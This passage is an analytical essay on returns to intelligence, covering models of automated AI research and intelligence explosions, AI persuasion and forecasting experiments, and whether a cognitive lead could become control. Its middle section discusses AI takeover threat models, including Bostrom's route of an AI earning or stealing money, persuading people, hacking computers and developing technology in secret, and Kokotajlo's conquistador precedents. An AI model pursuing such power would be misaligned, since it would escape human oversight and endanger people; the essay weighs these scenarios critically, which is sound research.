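In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it takes to keep progress steady. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity, the growth obtained per unit of effort, fell 41-fold. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines in farming and medicine.

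Growth models of research usually express this with an equation from Jones's earlier work:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is the stock of technology, *R* is research effort, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, as the hundred teams did. A positive *β* means ideas get harder to find, so doubling the stock of technology less than doubles the rate of progress.

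*β* measures how much harder research becomes as discoveries accumulate. It does not measure how much more a clever researcher achieves than an average one, because ability enters the equation through *R*. If a gifted chip designer does the work of ten ordinary ones today, she may still do so when the next doubling takes twice as much work. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so a researcher with twice the pay counts as two. Their method therefore assumes how many ordinary researchers a more able one equals, and cannot test that assumption.

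### When research improves the researcher

An AI takeoff would be driven by a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, then doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do all of this research, software progress alone could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware.

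Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, measure the returns to research effort with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is 1.5, doubling effort makes software about 2.8 times as efficient. This allows 2.8 times as many automated researchers, more than enough to double effort again. If *r* is 0.8, the same doubling allows only 1.7 times as many, and progress slows.

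Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. The estimate from computer chess is lower, at 0.83, which would make progress gradually slow. All these estimates come from past progress by human researchers, so applying them to automated researchers assumes that the returns would be the same.

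A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop AI from speeding up its own improvement. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether extra researchers can make up for such a shortage. Its two models give opposite answers. In one, researchers and computing power can replace each other. The other assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. In that model, researchers cannot replace computing power, and many more automated researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Nobody outside the companies knows how large useful experiments need to be.

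### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the equation above, a thousand weak researchers can also substitute for a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

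In his model, *L* human researchers can do every task, and AI can do a share *α* of them. The AI runs on a fixed stock of chips and does as much work as *X* human researchers would. Good work on one task only partly makes up for neglect of another, and a number *σ* between 0 and 1 measures how far it does. Two ceilings then limit total research effort:

effort ≤ *L* + *X*

effort ≤ *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

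Tadepalli sets *σ* at 0.61. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers that automates half its tasks can do at most the work of about 5,900 researchers, however cheap AI becomes, because the remaining human tasks limit its output. At 90% automation, the limit is about 367,000. But if the laboratory's chips supply the work of only 9,000 researchers, the total cannot exceed 10,000. With more capable AI, the laboratory would only spread the same chips over more tasks.

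Progress can therefore keep accelerating only if both ceilings rise fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of ideas. Each condition turns into a ratio of growth rates, measured over a period when research inputs grew steadily:

efficiency return = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research input)

capability return = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1 − *σ*) × growth of research input)

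Both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. He estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.86 and 0.92, and dividing the second by the first gives an efficiency return of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling of effort.

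Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. He calculates a capability return of 3.45.

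The calculation assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test, and that an AI able to do a 20-hour task can do every shorter one. The capability estimate could be far off if either assumption fails.

Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times from a plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose. A more reliable result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, because published estimates of it differ more than tenfold.

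The model leaves out computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. It also treats an AI that surpasses the best human at a task, such as choosing which experiments to run, as just a cheaper AI. In the model, one brilliant choice of experiment is worth the same as many adequate ones. This is the problem of Radford and the students on a smaller scale, so the model cannot show what superhuman ability is worth.

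### Whether today's loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study this question using measured gains from one AI model to the next. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. For each link in this loop, the researchers express the effect as the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, then multiply these figures together. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without extra staff or chips.

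They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They set the return on research effort at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Past models gained about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in training computation, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points. The loop then sustains itself only if one extra index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

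To see how close current AI comes to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 index points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that the earlier model gave researchers no speed-up. For the later one, they used a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product of the links is about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

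The answer depends on when the gain came and how large it was. If all of it came over the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold rather than fourfold, the average was about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

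Their paper comes closest to directly estimating how many copies of a weaker AI match one copy of a more able one. Earlier work on trading computation during training for computation during use implies that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies. Compounded over 16 points, this means one copy of the better model would match between 11 and 120 copies of the weaker one. The estimate divides results from two studies of different tasks and older models, so the true figure may fall outside even this wide range.

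It still allows a rough check on the threshold. If an index point is worth 35% more copies, the gain in research productivity reaches 15% only when a company spends about half its research budget on running AI researchers. If a point is worth 16% more copies, the company would have to spend almost the whole budget on them. Companies do not publish that share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not give the starting share.

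An acceleration could also be narrow or brief. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", with the largest gains where results are quick to check, as in coding and parts of mathematics. AI might improve rapidly at optimising its own code without becoming much better at medicine or management.

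In a 2026 note for METR, two of the same researchers write that the link from capability to the speed of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. That link is the technological return to cognitive capacity in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues write that both "the returns to intelligence" and the ways AI systems differ from people are poorly understood.

### What developers report about their own speed

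AI companies now publish figures on how AI affects their own research. Cunningham et al. and Chan et al. collect most of the figures below. The last row comes from a chart in an OpenAI report that Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described on his blog.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | From low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
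| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | More code may not mean more progress |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | The company rates itself |
| Self-reported speed-up among technical workers, METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | People misjudge their own speed |
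| Self-reported speed-up among Anthropic's technical staff | About 4 times | Probably too high |
| Median daily AI spending per OpenAI researcher | From near $0 to about $600, February to August 2026 | Measures use, not output |

Every measure is rising, so AI is clearly doing more of the work. It is much less clear how much faster the research goes, since a company could spend ten times as much on AI and get only a modest benefit. If coding takes 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before.

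In a randomised trial, Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random half of them. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it is still a good reason to doubt that people can judge their own speed-up.

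Tests of research judgement measure ability more directly. Anthropic compared AI with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Its 2025 models made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Recent models also generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still fail many complex debugging tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without human help.

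### Beyond the human range

Evidence from people extends only as far as the best human scientists, and the scales that measure human ability stop making sense beyond that point. IQ scores express rank, so a score of 145 means that about one person in 740 scores higher. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, more than are alive, so no test could establish what it means. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contestant cannot score more than 42 points, however able she is.

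Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that even where a scale continues, the shape of progress depends partly on the measure chosen. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. A gain of 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning.

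Whether returns to ability diminish therefore depends partly on the scale we use to measure ability. In the earlier worked example, output rises as the fourth power of *c*, but if we relabeled *c*⁴ as "capacity", output would be proportional to capacity. The output from a given amount of effort would stay the same, because the change of units cancels between the production return and the technological return. Similarly, changing the units of the capability index in Cunningham and colleagues' threshold changes both the 6.5 and the 15%, but not their product.

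Extrapolation is risky even when it avoids the problem of units. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range cannot settle whether growth eventually runs away, because weak returns at one stage can be followed by strong returns at another. A return above 1 is limited evidence for continued acceleration, and noise matters most when the estimate is close to 1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency return, for example, has a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

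As with Fermi's pile, growth also depends on how long each round takes. Suppose AI doubles its own research speed in each round. If the first round takes 24 months, the next takes 12, then 6, then 3 and so on, and infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Now suppose no round can take less than 3 months, which is about how long some of the largest training runs last today. Once rounds reached that minimum, research speed would double every 3 months, a 16-fold increase each year, but it would never become infinite. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, and that the growth rate would level off when AI reached it.

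Some limits would apply to any mind. If software already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts and would still face unpredictable systems. How much these limits matter depends on the field. An AI can check a proof or a program within seconds, but in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. A much cleverer biologist would gain mainly by needing fewer experiments.

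Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how extra AI capability affects researchers' productivity. A laboratory could assign models of different capability to similar teams and compare what the teams discover. The trial would measure the technological return directly, up to the level of the best model available at the time.

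## Strategic returns: what extra ability yields in contests for power

A general or a parliamentary candidate succeeds only by beating other people who are also trying to win. Strategic control means prevailing over thinking rivals like these. Like the fitness return, the strategic return on extra ability depends on how able the rivals are.

The return also depends on how close the contest is. Suppose cleverer advisers would add two percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. A candidate on course for 49% would win with 51% and gain all the powers of the office. A candidate on course for 30% would still lose, and one on course for 60% would win without them. In research, by contrast, a small improvement usually has some value whatever rival laboratories are doing.

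The gain can also be short-lived, because a new tactic stops helping an army once the enemy uses it too.

### From status in a band to power in a state

Evidence about foragers is more relevant to contests for power than to science, because fitness returns and strategic returns both measure success against rivals. Tsimane men, for example, gained prestige through leadership and oratory, which politicians still need. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a correlation of only 0.18 between status and reproductive success among foragers, which might suggest that power brings little benefit.

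Evidence from foragers would lead us to underestimate what ability yields in modern contests for power, because foragers could gain little power over one another. An influential forager could talk only to the few dozen people around him, and anyone who resented him could move to another camp or join with others against him. He had no treasury or army. A modern head of government makes decisions that affect millions of people, so the same difference in ability can have far larger consequences, even if it brings no extra children.

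AI differs from both kinds of leader. A politician has to delegate to people with aims of their own, but a company can run thousands of equally able copies of an AI, each of which can write in seconds what takes a person minutes. An AI in control of bank accounts or machines could also act without first winning over the people who used to run them. Without that control, it starts out weaker than the forager, who could use weapons and call on relatives for help.

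### Swedish politicians and chief executives

The forager studies show what status brought, but not how much cognitive capacity helped a man get it. Swedish records provide evidence on that link in a modern state. Some economic models predict that less able people will go into politics, because abler people can earn more elsewhere and leave governing to others. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction on Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament in *Who Becomes A Politician?*. On average, the politicians were significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. The difference remained after accounting for family background, so family connections cannot explain all of it. Politicians from poorer families were especially able.

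Company bosses show a similar pattern. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies to data on their cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height at age 18. Noncognitive ability covers traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. On the three measures combined, the median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population. At least half of these executives therefore came from the top 5%, so a man in that group was at least 19 times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it.

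That is a strong effect, but noncognitive ability set the executives apart from other skilled professionals more than cognitive ability did. Most men in the top 5% never run a large company. Adams and colleagues, in an earlier version of the study, put large-company chief executives in the top 0.2% by pay and attributed less than a quarter of these executives' pay premium over the population to the three traits. They concluded that the traits are probably necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

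Willingness to do the job may account for some of the rest. According to Science Norway, a research news site, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of the ablest people think the job's pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money. If so, the Swedish figures understate how much ability could help someone determined to gain power. The figures also come from a peaceful democracy with strong laws, and they cover differences between people, which are small compared with the gap an AI might open up.

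### Can a cognitive lead become control?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a large enough cognitive lead could give one AI, or the project that controls it, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Even if it started without soldiers or money, the AI could earn or steal money, persuade people to do physical work for it, break into computers and develop new technology in secret. If it was good at improving itself, it could acquire any of these skills it lacked.

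Bostrom thought this outcome more likely if takeoff is fast, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its only rival, and its odds of winning equal the ratio of its capacity to the rival's. If capacity doubles every two years, the leader is 1.19 times as capable and wins 54% of the time. If capacity doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable and wins more than 98% of the time. A leader in a slow takeoff also does better if the contest magnifies small differences. If the odds rise with the tenth power of relative capacity, the leader that is 1.19 times as capable wins 85% of the time.

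These figures rest on the assumption that capacity decides the contest, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that we should ask about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people gained it mainly through tools, not better brains. In a later guide to the essay, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A better plan for a factory, for example, does not supply the land, permits or money. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor said that even a capable system has real power only if people and institutions choose to give it some.

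Narayanan and Kapoor also think human mental limits rarely matter as much as they do in chess, where computers are far better than people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *ai is not normal technology*, a critic replied that both predictions had already failed or soon would.

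The two sides agree that an AI needs access and resources, but they disagree about how easily it could get them by talking, trading or hacking. Its skill at persuasion and prediction therefore matters to both sides.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison so far of AI and human persuaders. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then paired each of them at random with a human persuader or an AI, without saying which. Each pair exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

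| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked up what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but were not significantly more persuasive. None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI.

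The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached champion debaters, but no better. Its advantage is therefore mostly evidence of a return to speed and ready knowledge.

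More speed would probably bring diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so 1.6 doublings brought a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, an AI would need 74 claims to gain the next 2.6 points. An average reader already needs more than seven minutes, about half the conversation, to read six replies of 294 words, so readers would soon run out of time.

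In a separate experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. This comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because donors give up money, but people who donate a few pence to a children's charity are not clearly acting against their own interests. The experiments do show that skilled people were far from the limit of how persuasive text can be.

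Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. If only one campaign had such an AI and it reached one voter in ten, it would shift the average attitude by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points by the following year, which could decide only a close election.

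Participants also heard just one side. If rival campaigns used equally good AI, much of the effect would cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that build the models, because they decide which positions a model will generate arguments for. AI's scale could matter more than its skill. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A thousand copies of an AI could hold that many ten-minute conversations in under two hours, if the campaign could find 10,000 people willing to talk to it.

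### AI against expert forecasters

A strategist also needs to know what is likely to happen. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means the data gave almost no reason to think its accuracy differed from the superforecasters'.

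The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions, and it adjusts statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the problem among its caveats and plans a new round with human forecasters.

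Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that high scores on some ForecastBench questions are weak evidence of independent judgement. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability, and ForecastBench gives forecasters that price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 2026, none reliably beat the price, and 442 did worse. Someone who just repeated the price could therefore have kept up with the leaders.

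The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, using a score on which 0 means a tie. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the larger number of bots did not make up for their lower average skill.

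Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in September 2026. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens such results to exhibition matches. He attributes the machines' main advantage to labour, since an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

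Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. The bots have caught up with professionals without clearly passing them, and the change between spring and summer was too small to show whether they are still improving or have leveled off.

Strategy also needs conditional forecasts, which these tournaments mostly leave out. A minister considering sanctions wants to know what will happen if she imposes them and if she doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was improving at them but still behind the top superforecasters.

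### The Spanish conquests as a precedent

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) concluded from history that a small group with slightly better technology and more strategic experience can defeat a far larger society. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each led a few hundred Spaniards against an American empire of millions and won. In the same period Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo inferred that an AI might not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He added that he is not a historian and was unsure how the conquerors had managed it.

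The main objection is that disease helped the Spanish win. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, it contributed as much to Cortés's victory in 1521 as military resources and strategy did. Pizarro arrived in Peru after an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war between his sons.

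Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have faced forces perhaps 1,000 times as strong as their own, instead of 10,000 times. This treats strength as proportional to the number of survivors. But an army that has lost its ruler, his heir and many of its officers may hardly be able to fight, and would then have far less than 10% of its strength left.

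The Spaniards were also less outnumbered than they seem. Most of the soldiers on both sides at Tenochtitlán were Indigenous Americans, because peoples who resented Aztec rule had joined Cortés. Pizarro also made local alliances, after he had ambushed and captured the emperor Atahualpa, whose army of some forty thousand was nearby. These alliances fit Bostrom's expectation that an AI could gain power through other people. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since Cortés's allies already had weapons and a grievance, neither of which he could have created.

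Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, so his is the cleanest of the three cases. But he took ports he could attack from the sea, where Portuguese ships and guns counted most, and did not conquer large inland states. He also failed to take Aden in 1513. A fair count would include other failures, such as the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, of whom four reached Mexico.

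The conquerors were no cleverer than the people they defeated, so the conquests don't measure the strategic return to cognitive capacity. They show how much ships, steel, horses and experience of earlier conquests helped against equally able opponents. The precedent is relevant to AI if greater cognitive capacity would quickly bring comparable tools, which depends on the technological return.

### How much room is left above people

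Chess has a great deal of room above the human level. Both players see the whole board and there are no dice, so a better search for moves translates directly into wins. Most contests for power involve chance. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

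*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for one who says 70%, so nearly all the error comes from chance.

How much room remains in forecasting therefore depends on how much of world politics is chance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander uses a scale on which the average person scores 0, the best AI 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He guesses by analogy that AI might level off at 56 or 65, supposing that its lead over people will be about as large as earlier advances in forecasting. He gives only about 70% odds to AI going far beyond the best people. He has a good reason to expect more room in politics than in sport, because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched,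 while nobody arranges wars or elections to be hard to predict.

A tiny gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to someone who can use it repeatedly. If a market prices an event with a 70% chance at 60 cents on the dollar, a trader who knows the true chance can stake a quarter of her money on it. One bet like this typically raises her wealth by about 2.2%, and a hundred independent ones would typically multiply it almost ninefold. One of the founders of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably helped. FutureSearch, a competitor, gained 6% on $100,000 over about three months.

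These profits come from other traders and shrink as better forecasters move the price towards 70 cents. Much of a forecast's value in a contest comes from rivals not having it. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and that ordinary investors may soon be unable to profit on these sites. He also worries that Russia or China might have better systems.

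Missing information also limits a strategist. If a president has told nobody whether he will invade, an AI that has read every newspaper can estimate the odds but cannot know the answer, and one intercepted message may be worth more than any amount of reasoning. A rival can also be unpredictable on purpose. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random wins a third of the games on average, loses a third and draws a third, however clever the opponent is.

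AI probably has the most room to outperform people in work that rewards speed and volume, such as text conversations, research for forecasts and trades on small pricing errors. In such work, an AI can accumulate thousands of small gains and use the money or supporters it wins for the next task. It has much less room to outperform people when the outcome depends on one uncertain event or an opponent's secret. Taking a port still requires ships, and an AI without any would have to buy them, build them or persuade somebody who has a fleet. Persuading a fleet's commander is much harder than shifting a stranger's opinion by a few points, and none of the experiments has tested anything like it.

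## The argument that modest evolutionary returns imply modest returns for AI

If being cleverer were very useful, natural selection should have made people cleverer than they are. That thought leads to an argument against a dramatic AI takeoff:

1. At the human level, more intelligence brought foragers little extra fitness.
2. The fitness return on intelligence measures what intelligence can achieve.
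3. The returns keep the same shape beyond the human level and in settings other than foraging.

An AI that surpassed people would therefore gain little by it.

Few people seem to have defended this argument in print. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he knew of no lengthy defense of even the broader view that AI self-improvement would fizzle out, though he added that people who expect nothing interesting to happen have little reason to write papers about it. In online discussions, people mostly raise the evolutionary argument as a question or a passing doubt, asking why natural selection stopped where it did if intelligence did so much for our ancestors.

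### Exceptional people and exceptional power

A related published argument uses living people instead of foragers. Francois Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, wrote in a 2017 essay that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". He reasoned that if brains were the main limit on what people can do, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he concluded that the limit lies in people's surroundings. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges.

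Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main objection is that people differ very little from one another compared with how much an AI could differ from them. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Einstein is also unlikely to have had complex mental machinery that other people lack, because complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species. If a new ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for selection to favour the parts strongly. Likewise, nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that an ape with a different brain would walk on the Moon.

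The MIRI reply also uses the example of Go. No human, however gifted, could have reinvented the theory of the game alone and then beaten the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. This is good evidence that performance can exceed the human best. It is weaker evidence about power, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games on a computer, while nobody can rehearse a famine or an election that way.

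Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, solves the hard problems. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Kasparov won, although his opponents together had thousands of times as much brain tissue. But thousands of people build an aircraft by dividing up the work, which is hard to do in chess.

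The Swedish records of executives and politicians partly support Chollet, since most very able men held no power. But those men differed little in ability, so Chollet's observation is good evidence that a small advantage in ability rarely brings great power, but poor evidence about the effect of a large advantage.

### Did the returns level off?

The premise that extra intelligence brought foragers little is almost bound to be true in one sense, because the net benefit of slightly more intelligence is close to zero wherever selection has reached an optimum. But a rough estimate from living foragers is about 2% more surviving children for each standard deviation of capacity, which would still be strong selection.

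The main evidence that the evolutionary return to intelligence dwindled is that human brains stopped growing and then shrank by about 11% after the ice ages. Yudkowsky infers that either extra cognition no longer added much fitness or extra brain tissue no longer added much cognition. A commenter on his paper called this circular, because our only evidence of ancient people's fitness is the brain sizes that fitness is supposed to explain.

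The inference also leaves out changes in the burden a brain places on its owner. In the earlier worked example, if scarcer food made each unit of capacity 12% more burdensome, the best capacity would fall by about 11%, even with no change in the benefits of thinking.

Christopher Ruff, Erik Trinkaus and Trenton Holliday reported in 1997 that human bodies had become smaller over the past 35,000 years, along with human brains. Larger bodies usually have larger brains, so part of the shrinkage in brains may have nothing to do with thinking.

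Selection can continue to favour ability while brains shrink, and genetic evidence, if anything, points to that. Ali Akbari and colleagues (2024) compared DNA from more than 8,000 ancient people of western Eurasia with DNA from living people. Over roughly the past 10,000 years, combinations of gene variants that are associated today with higher scores on intelligence tests became more common. Akbari and colleagues warn that these associations come from modern industrial societies, so the variants may have spread because of some other effect.

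Intelligence could also have had a fitness return of zero while remaining very useful. The economist David Friedman, in *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, compares clever people to tall giraffes. When tall giraffes are rare, they have the high leaves to themselves. As they become common, they strip those leaves, until the extra food only offsets the disadvantages of a longer neck and shorter giraffes do equally well. Likewise, as clever people become more common, more of the work that only they can do is already getting done, so an additional clever person gains less.

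This can hide the value of an ability. Suppose cleverness lowers fitness by 2% because of the extra food it requires, and raises it by 4% × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of clever people. When clever people are rare, they have a net advantage of nearly 2%. They become more common until they make up half the population, at which point both types have the same number of children on average. An anthropologist who counted those children would find no return to cleverness, even if the clever half did all the planning that kept the camp alive.

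### Why the best brain for a forager need not be the best brain

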